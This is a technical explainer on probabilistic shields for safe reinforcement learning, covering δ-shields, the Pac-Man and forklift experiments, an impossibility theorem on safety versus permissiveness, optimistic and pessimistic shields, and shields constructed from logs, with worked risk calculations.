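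The probability that a ghost at v moves to v′ while Pac-Man is in zone c is

(observed moves from v to v′ with Pac-Man in c) / (all observed moves from v with Pac-Man in c).

Suppose a ghost at a junction went north 60 of the 80 times Pac-Man was north of it. The model then gives this move a probability of 0.75. A move the ghost never made gets probability 0, so the shield will not guard against it.

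The next step is to build the safety-relevant MDP. Each of its states records where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and whose turn it is. Pac-Man chooses his move, and then each ghost moves at random according to its model. The MDP omits the dots because they affect the score but not the danger. For one maze, this reduces the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹², which still takes further tricks to handle.

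### The rule

The model checker computes the minimal risk m(t) of every state t. The risk of taking action a in state s is then

risk(s, a) = Σₜ P(s, a, t) × m(t),

which assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The lowest of these risks in s is m(s). For a number δ from 0 to 1, the δ-shield permits a if

δ × risk(s, a) ≤ m(s).

A larger δ makes the shield stricter. With δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.1, it allows actions up to ten times as risky as the safest one, with δ = 0.5 up to twice as risky, and with δ = 1 only the safest actions. The paper's introduction can be confusing here because it describes δ as a threshold for the increase in risk, and raising a threshold of that kind would make the shield looser.

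On the ledge, the rule depends on these numbers:

| State | Risk of careful | Risk of fast | Shield permits fast if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 0.0396 | 0.118 | δ is at most about 0.336 |
| Ledge | 0.02 | 0.10 | δ is at most 0.2 |

The last column is the risk of "careful" divided by the risk of "fast". Three values of δ lead to three different shields:

| δ | Fast at the entrance | Fast on the ledge | Highest possible crash probability |
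|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | permitted | permitted | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | permitted | blocked | 0.118 |
| 0.5 | blocked | blocked | 0.0396 |

The rule does not use the owner's limit of 0.15. With δ = 0.1, the robot can exceed that limit by moving fast in both places. With δ = 0.5, the shield would block fast movement even if the owner accepted a risk of 0.20, which no policy can exceed.

Moving fast instead of carefully adds almost the same risk in both places, 0.0784 at the entrance and 0.08 on the ledge. The shield treats the two places differently because it compares ratios, and fast movement is three times as risky as careful movement at the entrance but five times as risky on the ledge. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* also tests an additive variant, which limits the difference in risk instead. A margin of 0.10 would permit fast movement in both places, and a margin of 0.05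 in neither.

The model checker computes each risk for an agent that takes the safest actions later on. The shield never blocks those actions, so adding it does not change the risks. The model checker can therefore work out the shield for each state separately and store the risks in a table. If δ changes while the agent is running, the shield only has to repeat the comparison with the stored risks.

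### Always at least one action

The safest action in a state has risk m(s), and δ × m(s) is never larger than m(s). The shield therefore always permits the safest action, however dangerous the state is.

An absolute limit can leave the agent with no action. In the simplified drone example, suppose the wind diverts 5% of all moves and the shield blocks every action with a risk above 0.03. In cell 2A, flying north has a risk of only 0.0025, so the shield permits it. But the wind may carry the drone to 3B, where flying north has a risk of 0.05 and flying east ends in a certain crash. The shield would block both actions, while a δ-shield would at least permit flying north.

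Jansen and colleagues also consider a more cautious absolute limit, where the risk of an action is calculated as if the agent will make the worst possible choices afterwards. A careful step at the entrance then has a risk of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118. A limit of 0.10 would block both careful and fast movement there, although a robot that always moves carefully crashes with probability 0.0396. They reject this version because it can leave the agent without an allowed action and may restrict it too much.

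Later shields combine an absolute limit on risk with a rule for states where no action meets it. The shield by Könighofer and colleagues permits an action if its minimal risk over the next h steps is at most a fixed threshold. If no action qualifies, the shield can either permit only the safest one or switch to a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield with two parameters, θ and κ. The shield permits every action with a risk of at most θ over the next h steps. If no action meets this limit, it permits the actions whose risk is within κ of the lowest risk. With θ = 0.03, κ = 0.01 and h large enough to cover the whole flight, the shield would permit only "north" in both 2A and 3B. In 1A it would permit "north", which has no risk, and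 "east", which has a risk of about 0.0024.

### Very low and very high risks

A δ-shield would block "east" in 1A. The lowest risk there is 0, so the rule becomes δ × risk ≤ 0, which only an action without risk can satisfy when δ is above 0. Likewise, if the robot could wait at the entrance, the shield would permit only waiting.

If the minimal risk in the starting state is zero, a δ-shield with δ > 0 behaves exactly like a classical shield, because actions without risk lead only to states where the minimal risk is again zero.

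*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* confirms this in four simulated environments, all with a minimal risk of zero at the start. The δ-shield permitted no risky choice in any of them, whatever the value of δ. The additive variant can permit some risk in such environments, but it often acted either like a classical shield or like no shield at all. In a power-management task, for example, an agent that ignored safety reached a bad state with probability 0.479, and the additive shield blocked none of its actions. The paper describes δ as hard to tune.

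At high risks the rule has the opposite problem and can allow too much. No risk is larger than 1, so if the lowest risk in a state is at least δ, every action passes the test. In 3B the lowest risk is 0.05. A shield with δ = 0.05 would therefore let the drone fly east, where it is certain to crash into the building, although the same shield would block an action with a risk of 0.0024 in 1A. A drone that starts in 2A could end up in 3B through bad luck with the wind.

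Comparing each action with the safest one is also a reason to limit how far ahead the shield looks. In the examples of Jansen and colleagues, the probability of an eventual violation is often 1 if the game goes on forever. All actions would then have the same risk, and the shield would block none of them. They therefore count only violations within a fixed number of steps (10 in their experiments). They add that errors in the learned model of the ghosts accumulate over longer horizons.

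The horizon can change which actions the shield blocks. If the robot's shield looked only one step ahead, the risks on the ledge would be 0.01 for careful movement and 0.10 for fast movement, a ratio of 0.1 instead of 0.2. With δ = 0.15, the one-step shield would block fast movement there, while a shield with an unlimited horizon would permit it.

### Loosening the shield when progress stalls

A strict shield can keep an agent from finishing its task. For example, Pac-Man might never collect the last dots if they lie in a corridor where a ghost spends most of its time. Jansen and colleagues propose a method they call iterative weakening, which lowers δ to δ − ε when the agent stops making progress. The shield then permits more actions. As soon as the agent makes progress again, δ returns to its old value.

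Suppose the robot's shield has δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.15. On the ledge it permits only careful steps, and half of these leave the robot where it is. If the robot is still there after, say, five steps, the shield lowers δ to 0.15 and permits a fast step, which has a risk of 0.10 instead of the careful step's 0.02.

The designer has to decide what counts as progress, which takes some knowledge of the task. Weakening also does little where the lowest risk is zero, because the shield blocks every risky action until δ reaches 0 and then permits all of them. The usual argument that learning still converges behind a shield assumes that the shield's restrictions are fixed, so it does not cover a δ that changes during training.

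Könighofer and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to the agent's skill. The shield would become stricter when the agent learns behaviour that takes it closer to danger, and looser as the agent becomes more proficient. This could conflict with iterative weakening when an inexperienced agent makes no progress, because iterative weakening would loosen the shield, while a shield that adjusts to skill would stay strict until the agent improved.

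Jansen and colleagues also briefly mention the option of including the agent's goal in the temporal logic formula. The agent would then optimise its performance on the condition that it stays safe enough.

### Learning to play Pac-Man

Jansen and colleagues trained agents with and without a δ-shield for 300 episodes each. In the Pac-Man game, an episode ends when Pac-Man has collected all the dots, which earns 500 points, or when a ghost catches him, which loses 500. Each dot earns 10 points and each step loses 1.

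The agent learned by approximate Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the value of an action as a weighted sum of a few features and adjusts the weights after each step. The three features for Pac-Man were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. The agent took a random action 5% of the time. Jansen and colleagues describe the resulting policies as basic reflex controllers.

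| Maze | Ghosts | Time to build the shield | Average score without / with shield | Win rate without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | −359.6 / 535.3 | 0.04 / 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | −195.6 / 253.9 | 0.04 / 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | −220.8 / −40.5 | 0.01 / 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | −129.3 / 339.9 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Every game ends in a win or a capture. With one ghost, the shield reduced captures from 96% of games to 16%. With three ghosts, it reduced them only from 99% to 93%, and with four, Pac-Man lost every game with or without the shield. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield that looks ten steps ahead cannot stop several ghosts from encircling Pac-Man before he finishes the game.

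The shield still raised the score in the largest maze, because Pac-Man survived longer. An average of 339.9 despite the 500-point penalty means that he collected at least 84 dots per game, compared with at least 37 without the shield. But if the requirement is that no ghost ever catches Pac-Man, the shield only delayed the violation.

These are averages over the training phase, with the shield in place throughout. They do not show how well the shielded agent would play without the shield after training, or how good the unshielded agent would eventually become. In *4 approximate q learning*, a course exercise with a similar learner, a correct program should win nearly every game in a small maze after 2,000 training games without a shield. The mazes and features may differ, but 300 episodes may have been too few for the unshielded agent. Jansen and colleagues claim that learning with a shield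 needs "orders of magnitude fewer episodes", but to measure that, they would have had to keep training the unshielded agent until it caught up.

The two agents also had different information. The shield used a model of each ghost and looked ten steps ahead, while the learner's features covered only the immediate surroundings and the nearest dot. Part of the gain may therefore come from planning with a good model, which an agent could also do without a shield. Jansen and colleagues do not compare their shield with such a planner or with another kind of shield. They used iterative weakening in these experiments but do not report the values of δ and ε, the number of training runs or how much the results varied between them.

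### Forklifts in a warehouse

In the second case study, the agent controls a forklift that collects packages from shelves and takes them to an exit. Other forklifts do the same, and some corridors are too narrow for two of them to pass. The agent earns 20 points for loading a package and 20 for delivering it, and loses 1 point for each step. The episode ends with a bonus of 500 when the agent has delivered everything, or with a penalty of 500 when it collides with another forklift.

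The same learner used five features: whether the forklift was loaded, the distances to the next package and to the exit, and whether another forklift was three steps or one step away. This time, Jansen and colleagues varied the number of crossings at which the shield was active, starting with those closest to the exit, where traffic is heaviest.

| Shielded crossings | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
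| 0 | −186 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −27.6 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 303 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 |

Shielding the first four crossings produced about 80% of the improvement in the score, and shielding more than eight had very little further effect. A designer who knows where collisions are likely can therefore get most of the benefit from a shield that covers only a small part of the warehouse. But even with eight crossings shielded, 29% of the episodes ended without a full delivery.

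## Why limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total

A δ-shield does not use the owner's risk limit, λ. A shield could use it by permitting every action whose risk is at most λ, but the total risk could still exceed λ. For the robot, λ is 0.15, so this rule permits fast movement both at the entrance, where its risk is 0.118, and on the ledge, where its risk is 0.10. A robot that moves fast in both places crashes with probability 0.19.

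The figure of 0.118 assumes that the robot moves carefully once it is on the ledge, but the rule does not require this. Whether a fast step on the ledge is acceptable depends on the robot's step at the entrance, because the total risk is 0.118 if that step was careful and 0.19 if it was fast. The robot's state is "ledge" in both cases, so a rule that uses only the current state cannot permit the fast step in one case and block it in the other.

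The excess grows with the number of risky steps. Suppose a robot must pass ten gaps, each with a safe detour and a shortcut that causes a crash with probability 0.15. Each shortcut meets the limit on its own, because the robot could take the detour at every later gap. A robot that takes all ten shortcuts crashes with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80.

δ-shields have the same weakness. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, the preprint version of the δ-shield paper, concede that a sequence of bad choices may violate the requirement with high probability.

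### Whether past risks should count

Könighofer and colleagues discuss the problem with a small example. An agent may reach a bad state within four steps with probability at most 0.1, and a policy meets this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. The agent has made its first move and now wants to take the risky action. The shield could

- permit it, because the agent can still avoid the risky action from now on,
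- permit it only if the agent did not take it on the first move, or
- block it in any case.

They choose the first option and acknowledge that the agent may then take the risky action at every step and break the limit. They object that the second option's rules are hard to compute, tend to be conservative, and block actions because of earlier risks that the agent has already survived. The third option works in this example, but in other models it can block every action even though safe policies exist.

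The last objection is reasonable for a robot already on the ledge, because its next fast step ends in a crash with probability 0.10 however it got there. But the owner's limit covers all crossings that begin at the entrance, including those that end on the ledge. A shield that ignores the past enforces a weaker requirement, that the agent always has some way to keep its future risk low. Many practical shields ignore the past. Brorholt and colleagues, for example, leave past risk out of their shield to keep the computation tractable.

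Limits on single steps can bound the total risk if they add up to no more than the total limit, λ. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step its own limit in this way, and a backup policy trained for safety takes over when the risk of the agent's action exceeds that limit. An action's risk includes the probability that it immediately causes a violation, so if every action taken stays within its step's limit, these probabilities add up to at most λ.

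However, the designer has to divide the risk in advance. If the robot's first step gets 0.12 of the 0.15, the robot can move fast at the entrance but not on the ledge. If the first step gets 0.04 and the second 0.11, it can move fast only on the ledge. If each step gets 0.075, it cannot move fast in either place, although one fast step would be within the owner's limit.

### Shields with a memory

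*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* sets out a framework in which a shield is a function of the history so far and the choice the agent proposes. A choice can be random, such as "fast with probability 0.3, otherwise careful". The shield returns either the proposed choice unchanged or a replacement that uses only the safest actions. The history contains the states, the choices the shield returned earlier and the actions that resulted from them.

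The agent's policy and the shield together form a new policy, the shielded policy. A policy is safe if its risk from the starting state is at most λ. A shield allows a policy if it never changes any of the policy's choices. An ideal shield would have two properties:

- Strong safety: the shielded policy is safe, whatever policy the agent follows.
- Strong permissiveness: the shield allows every safe policy.

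When the limit λ is 0, the classical shield has both properties. For every λ strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield has both.

### The impossibility theorem

The proof for a limit of 0.5 uses a model with one random branch. A robot starts in a hall and moves to the left or right room, each with probability 0.5. In each room it can take a harmless action or a fatal one.

| Left room | Right room | Probability of a crash | Safe for λ = 0.5? |
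|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| fatal | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield is strongly permissive. It allows the policy in the second row, so it must permit the fatal action after the history "hall, left room". It also allows the policy in the third row, so it must permit the fatal action after "hall, right room". Now suppose the robot follows the policy in the last row. In either room, the history and the proposed choice are the same as under one of the two safe policies, so the shield permits the fatal action. The robot is certain to crash, so the shield is not strongly safe.

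Conversely, a strongly safe shield must block the fatal action in at least one room. It then changes the choice of a safe policy.

More memory or computing power would not help the shield, because the correct decision in the left room depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, and the history does not contain this.

The same argument works for other limits if we change the probabilities. For a limit of 0.15, the robot enters each room with probability 0.15 and otherwise goes straight to its goal. One fatal choice gives a risk of 0.15, and two give 0.30. For a limit of 0.9, the robot enters each room with probability 0.1 and otherwise crashes at once. One fatal choice then gives a risk of 0.9, and two give 1.

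The proof relies on the fact that if a shield allows two policies, it also allows every policy that acts like one or the other on each history. Mixing safe policies like this is harmless when the limit is 0. Any violation by the mixed policy would happen after finitely many steps, and one of the original policies could have produced the same history, so that policy would have been unsafe. When the limit is positive, each policy may use up the whole limit in a different branch, and the mixed policy then exceeds it.

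The theorem covers only shields whose inputs are the history and the proposed choice. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) also requires the agent to declare how much of its remaining risk it assigns to each possible next state. In the hall, where the agent has 0.5 to assign, it can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, because the average is 0.5, but it cannot assign 1 to both. It must commit before it knows which room it will enter. With this extra information, a shield can be safe and still admit every safe policy.

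### Two running tallies

Without such a declaration, a shield has to assume what the agent would have done in the branches that did not occur. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* defines an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest actions, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the riskiest. Brorholt and colleagues use "optimistic" differently, for a shield that assumes the most favourable values of unknown transition probabilities.

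The optimistic shield keeps a tally of incurred risk, which measures how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones. For a history with states s₀, …, sₖ and actions a₀, …, aₖ, where aₖ is the proposed action, it is

Σᵢ pᵢ × (risk(sᵢ, aᵢ) − m(sᵢ)).

Here pᵢ is the probability of the history up to sᵢ, given the choices the agent made. For a random choice, the risk is the average over the actions. The shield permits the choice if the tally stays at or below λ − m(s₀).

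The pessimistic shield keeps a tally of incurred safety, which measures how much safer the choices have been than the riskiest ones. Let worst(s, a) be the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes a now and the riskiest actions afterwards. The incurred safety is

Σᵢ pᵢ × (M(sᵢ) − worst(sᵢ, aᵢ)),

and the shield permits the choice if the tally is at least M(s₀) − λ. Both shields also permit any choice that uses only the safest actions, whatever the tally.

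For the robot, the terms in brackets are as follows.

| State | Action | Extra risk | Extra safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | careful | 0 | 0.19 − 0.118 = 0.072 |
| Entrance | fast | 0.118 − 0.0396 = 0.0784 | 0 |
| Ledge | careful | 0 | 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 |
| Ledge | fast | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 0 |

Each shield needs to store only the current tally and the probability of the history so far, and it updates both after each step.

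### The optimistic shield on the ledge

The optimistic shield has an allowance of 0.15 − 0.0396 = 0.1104. Suppose the agent always selects fast movement. At the entrance this uses 0.0784 of the allowance, so the shield permits it. The robot then reaches the ledge with probability 0.90, where a fast step would add 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.072. This would raise the tally to 0.1504, which exceeds the allowance, so the shield blocks the step and the robot moves carefully.

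If the robot is still on the ledge afterwards, the probability of its history has fallen to 0.45. A fast step would now add 0.036 and bring the tally to 0.1144, which is still too high. After one more careful step, the probability is 0.225, so a fast step would add only 0.018. That would bring the tally to 0.0964, which is within the allowance, so the shield permits the step. The step is as dangerous as before, but it adds less to the total because only 225 of 1,000 crossings last this long. The crash probability for the whole crossing is 0.0396 + 0.0964 = 0.136.

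If the robot moves carefully at the entrance, it reaches the ledge with probability 0.98 and a tally of 0. A fast step there adds 0.98 × 0.08 = 0.0784 to the tally, and the shield permits it immediately.

The shield can also permit a risky action with a limited probability. After a fast start, 0.1104 − 0.0784 = 0.032 of the allowance is left, so the agent may propose "fast" on the ledge with a probability of up to 0.032/0.072 = 4/9. If it uses that maximum and moves carefully from then on, the total risk is exactly 0.15.

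### The pessimistic shield on the ledge

The maximal risk at the entrance is 0.19, so the pessimistic shield requires 0.19 − 0.15 = 0.04 of incurred safety. Fast movement at the entrance contributes nothing, and the shield blocks it. The careful step that replaces it contributes 0.072, which exceeds the requirement, so the shield permits fast movement on the ledge. The agent that always tries to move fast crashes with probability 0.118.

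The pessimistic shield also blocks a safe policy. A robot that moves fast at the entrance and carefully on the ledge has the same risk of 0.118, but nothing at the entrance shows that the robot will move carefully later. The optimistic shield permits both steps.

In the hall with two rooms, the contrast is larger. The optimistic shield has an allowance of 0.5. The fatal action in each room uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the shield permits it in both, and the robot can crash with probability 1. The pessimistic shield requires 0.5 of incurred safety. The fatal action contributes none in either room, so the shield permits only the harmless actions and the risk is 0. A safe shield could permit the fatal action in one of the rooms, provided it was always the same room.

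### Strong and weak guarantees

The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, and the pessimistic shield is strongly safe. Each has a weaker version of the other guarantee:

- Weak safety: on every finite history, the choices of the shielded policy match those of some safe policy.
- Weak permissiveness: if the shield changes a choice, some unsafe policy would have made the same choices up to and including that one.

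| Shield | Safety | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | weak | strong |
| Pessimistic | strong | weak |

The proofs compare the tally for one history with the sum over all branches. A policy's risk is m(s₀) plus the extra risk of its choices in every branch, weighted by the probability of reaching them. The tally contains only the terms along one history, and no term is negative, so a safe policy never exceeds the optimistic shield's allowance. This proves strong permissiveness. For weak safety, a policy can make the permitted choices along this history and the safest ones everywhere else. Its risk is then m(s₀) plus the tally, and this sum is at most λ.

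For the pessimistic shield, we subtract instead of adding, because a policy's risk is at most M(s₀) minus the incurred safety along any one history. If the shielded policy's tally reaches M(s₀) − λ on some history, its risk is at most λ. If the tally never reaches this amount, the shielded policy uses only the safest actions, so it is safe if any policy is. To show weak permissiveness, suppose the shield blocks a choice. A policy that makes the same choices along this history and the riskiest ones everywhere else has a risk of M(s₀) minus the tally, which is above λ.

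The optimistic shield does not change any policy that the pessimistic shield allows. If the limit and the minimal risk at the start are 0, both shields behave exactly like the classical shield.

The rule that permits every action with a risk of at most λ does not even have weak safety. It lets the robot move fast at the entrance and again on its first step on the ledge, and any policy that does both exceeds the limit. A δ-shield can fail in the same way. With δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.15, suppose the first state has one action with a risk of 0.15 and another with a risk of 0.30. The shield permits the second because it is only twice as risky, and no later choice can bring the total back within the limit. For every δ and λ strictly between 0 and 1, the δ-shield lacks weak safety in some models and weak permissiveness in others.

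Strong permissiveness is not always desirable, because a limit on the total risk from the start does not restrict what the agent does in unlikely situations. The delivery drone starts in cell 2A, and on each move there is a 5% chance that the wind diverts it. One policy flies north and, if the wind carries the drone to 3B, flies east from there into the building. The policy's risk from the start is only 0.05, so under a limit of 0.15 a strongly permissive shield has to allow it, even though flying north from 3B would almost certainly avoid the crash.

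### When one history is enough

On the ledge, the optimistic shield keeps every agent within the limit as long as the agent does not choose its actions at random. An unfinished crossing then has only one possible history of a given length, such as "entrance, ledge, ledge". The agent can't take further risks in other branches, so the tally includes all the extra risk up to that point, and the total is exactly 0.0396 plus the tally, as in the calculation that gave 0.136. But in the hall, each room has its own history and tally of 0.5, and neither tally includes the risk taken in the other room.

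An agent can also create branches by choosing at random. Suppose the robot moves fast at the entrance with probability 0.7 and always moves fast on the ledge. Two histories now lead to the ledge.

| First step | Probability of reaching the ledge this way | Tally after fast on the ledge |
|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 0.0549 + 0.0504 = 0.1053 |
| careful | 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.294 | 0.0549 + 0.0235 = 0.0784 |

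The 0.0549 is the incurred risk of the random choice at the entrance, 0.7 × 0.0784. Both tallies are below 0.1104, so the optimistic shield permits every step. But the robot crashes with probability

0.7 × 0.19 + 0.3 × 0.118 = 0.1684,

which is above the limit. Neither tally includes the risk of the fast step in the other branch.

The pessimistic shield prevents this. The random choice at the entrance has an incurred safety of only 0.3 × 0.072 = 0.0216, so the shield replaces it with a careful step. It would permit a random choice that moved fast with probability at most 4/9. At exactly 4/9, the robot could move fast on the ledge after either first step, and its total risk would be 0.15.

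## Two ways to keep the total risk within the limit

A shield that uses only the history and the proposed choice cannot both keep every agent within the limit and permit every safe policy. A designer can accept this and look for a safe shield that permits as much as possible of what a particular agent does. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* describes how to build such shields from records of the agent's behaviour. Alternatively, the agent can declare in advance how it will divide a risk budget among the possible next states, as in the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues.

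### Saturated shields

In the hall with two rooms and a limit of 0.5, the pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action in both rooms, although a safe shield could permit it in one. A safe shield is saturated if no other safe shield permits all the same policies and at least one more. A shield that permits the fatal action only in the left room is saturated, because permitting anything more in the right room would exceed the limit.

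Most models have many saturated shields. In the hall, for any p from 0 to 1, a shield can permit the fatal action with probability up to p in the left room and up to 1 − p in the right. The highest possible risk is then

0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5.

None of these shields is more permissive than another, because each permits some policies that the others block.

A saturated shield exists whenever there is a safe policy. The proof considers a sequence of safe shields, each more permissive than the last, and a combined shield that permits everything any of them permits. If the combined shield permitted an unsafe policy, that policy's risk would exceed the limit within a finite number of steps. Only finitely many histories are that short, so some shield in the sequence would already permit the policy's choices on all of them and would itself be unsafe. The combined shield is therefore safe,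 and the axiom of choice then gives a safe shield such that no other safe shield is more permissive. The proof does not show how to compute this shield, although linear programming can do so for models without loops.

Every saturated shield permits all the policies that the pessimistic shield permits. The optimistic shield permits all the policies that any saturated shield permits.

### Building a shield from a log

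Suppose a log lists the agent's past histories and the choice it proposed after each one. The construction goes through the log as follows:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry and tentatively permit its choice after its history, along with the earlier choices that lead there.
3. Compute the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield permits.
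4. Keep the addition if this risk is at most λ. Otherwise discard it.

For the third step, let V(h) be the highest risk after history h, which ends in state s. If the shield permits only the safest actions from there on, V(h) = m(s). Otherwise V(h) is the largest of m(s) and the values

Σₐ d(a) Σₜ P(s, a, t) × V(h, d, a, t)

for all the choices d that the shield has added after h. Here d(a) is the probability of action a, and "h, d, a, t" is the history one step later. The recursion ends because the list of additions is finite. For the robot and its limit of 0.15, a short log might give these results:

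| Proposed addition | Highest risk with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fast at the entrance | 0.118 | keep |
| Fast at the entrance, then fast on the ledge | 0.19 | discard |
| Careful at the entrance, then fast on the ledge | 0.118 | keep |
| Fast at the entrance, one careful step on the ledge, then fast | 0.154 | discard |
| Fast at the entrance, two careful steps on the ledge, then fast | 0.136 | keep |

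The optimistic shield makes the same decisions. The two shields differ when a policy has several branches, because the construction adds up the risk of every branch.

When the robot moves fast at the entrance with probability 0.7 and always moves fast on the ledge, the optimistic shield allows a total risk of 0.1684. For the same robot, the constructed shield first adds the random choice at the entrance, which gives a risk of about 0.094 if the robot moves carefully afterwards. If the next log entry is a fast step on the ledge after a fast start, the shield keeps it, which raises the risk to 0.145, and then has to discard the fast step after a careful start. If these two entries come in the opposite order, the shield keeps the fast step after a careful start, with a risk of 0.118, and discards the fast step after a fast start.

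The order of the log therefore determines which saturated shield the construction approaches. A choice that does little for the agent can use up the risk that a more useful choice needs later. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* suggests filtering the agent's choices through another shield first, so that fewer bad choices enter the log.

A discarded entry never becomes acceptable later, because further additions can only raise the highest risk. So for any finite log, some saturated shield makes the same decision on every entry as the constructed shield. The constructed shield may not be saturated yet. In the example with a risk of 0.145, it could still permit fast movement after a careful start with a probability of up to about 0.22.

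The shield can also permit any random mixture of the choices it permits after the same history. The risk of a mixture is an average of the risks of its parts, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

### Updating between episodes

The construction can also run while the agent is working. This online shield starts without a log and at first permits only the safest actions. During each episode, such as one crossing of the ledge, it records the actions the agent proposes. After the episode, it tests whether it can permit these actions too, and any it adds are allowed from the next episode. The robot would have to move carefully on its first crossing, even though a fast start is within the limit. If it proposed a fast start on that crossing, the shield would permit one on the second.

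Testing each proposal immediately and permitting it if it passes can break the limit, even though every shield along the way is safe. Suppose the robot in the hall enters the left room and proposes the fatal action. Adding this action to a shield that permits only harmless ones gives a risk of 0.5, so it passes the test. The same test would have permitted the fatal action in the right room if the robot had gone there instead, so the robot is certain to crash whichever room it enters.

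Each test checks a fixed shield, but with immediate updates the resulting shield depends on which room the robot happens to enter. When the shield changes only between episodes, it is fixed before the robot randomly enters a room. If the robot first enters the left room and proposes the fatal action, the shield permits that action in the left room from the next episode on and never permits it in the right room. The guarantee applies to each episode separately, so the expected number of crashes over 1,000 crossings can still be as high as 150.

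### Tests on four models

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* compares these shields on four models. One is a slippery corridor with a pit, on a 5 × 3 grid. Another is a power-management task, where a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The other two are drone deliveries on 13 × 8 and 21 × 15 grids, with obstacles and a zone where other drones fly.

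Each model had three agents. The greedy agent ignored safety, the timid agent had learned from rewards that favoured safe choices, and the random agent chose among the available actions with equal probability. Each agent had three limits, which makes 36 cases across all the models. The two measures were the probability of reaching a bad state within 50 steps and the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The offline shield used a log of one million steps, and the online shield's figures come from simulations of the same length.

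In the table below, the first number is the risk and the second is the share of permitted choices.

| Model and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 / 0.02 | 0 / 0.02 | 0.100 / 0.20 | 0.100 / 0.20 |
| Power management, greedy | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0 / 0.77 | 0.479 / 1 | 0.010 / 0.79 | 0.010 / 0.79 |
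| Power management, timid | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0 / 0.98 | 0.063 / 1 | 0 / 0.98 | 0 / 0.98 |
| Small drone grid, greedy | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0 / 0.21 | 0.240 / 1 | 0.160 / 0.54 | 0.200 / 0.66 |
| Small drone grid, random | 0.20 | 0.962 | 0 / 0.72 | 0.052 / 0.84 | 0 / 0.72 | 0 / 0.72 |
| Large drone grid, greedy | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0 / 0.16 | 0.139 / 0.92 | 0.197 / 0.73 | 0.200 / 0.74 |

In the power-management task with a limit of 0.01, the additive δ-shield blocks nothing, while the online shield lowers the greedy agent's risk from 0.479 to 0.010. The additive shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 cases, whereas the constructed shields are safe by design.

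The constructed shields' gain over a classical shield varies widely. In the corridor, the share of permitted choices rises from 2% to 20%, but in the power-management task with the strict limit it rises only from 77% to 79%. For the random agent on the small drone grid, there is no gain. A random agent rarely repeats a long history, so even a million steps may contain few of the histories that come up later. The timid agent in the power-management task stays within the limit without any shield, but the constructed shields still block 2% of its choices.

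The additive shield sometimes stays within the limit and permits more, as it does for the greedy agent on the large drone grid. Its rule does not guarantee this, so a designer would have to compute the shielded agent's risk, and do so again whenever the agent changed.

The pessimistic shield permitted almost the same share of choices as the classical shield in every case. Under the optimistic shield, the risk often exceeded the limit. For the greedy agent, it was 0.165 in the power-management task, where the limit was 0.01, and 0.586 on the large drone grid, where the limit was 0.20.

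All three agents had fixed policies. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its action probabilities, which are part of the history, so few histories may repeat exactly. The online shield might then permit less than it did in these tests.

### Ignoring the history

A memoryless shield permits or blocks a choice in a state regardless of how the agent got there. It is built the same way, except that each addition applies to a state instead of a history. The robot's shield could permit fast movement at the entrance or on the ledge, depending on which comes first in the log, but not in both places.

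A memoryless shield permits fewer combinations but needs less data, since one log entry covers every history that ends in the same state. This helped in the power-management task. With a limit of 0.20, the memoryless shield permitted all the choices of the timid and random agents, while the offline shield permitted 98% of the timid agent's choices and 84% of the random agent's. For the random agent on the small drone grid, the memoryless shield permitted 81% and the offline shield 72%. On the large drone grid, however, the memoryless shield was no more permissive than the classical shield in any of the nine cases. For the greedy agent in the corridor with a limit of 0.10, it permitted 2% of the choices, while the offline shield permitted 20%.

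A shield that uses only the last few steps of the history would be a compromise. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* defines one but does not test it.

### Speed and memory

The constructed shields are slower than the simpler ones. To check whether a choice is a mixture of permitted ones, they have to solve a small linear program, and the online shield also spends time on updates. These are the numbers of choices checked per second for the greedy agent with a limit of 0.20, including the time for the simulation:

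| Model | States | Classical | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 797 | 2,900 | 1,600 | 2,300 | 2,500 |
| Small drone grid | 1,859 | 2,700 | 700 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Large drone grid | about 87,000 | 2,200 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,600 |

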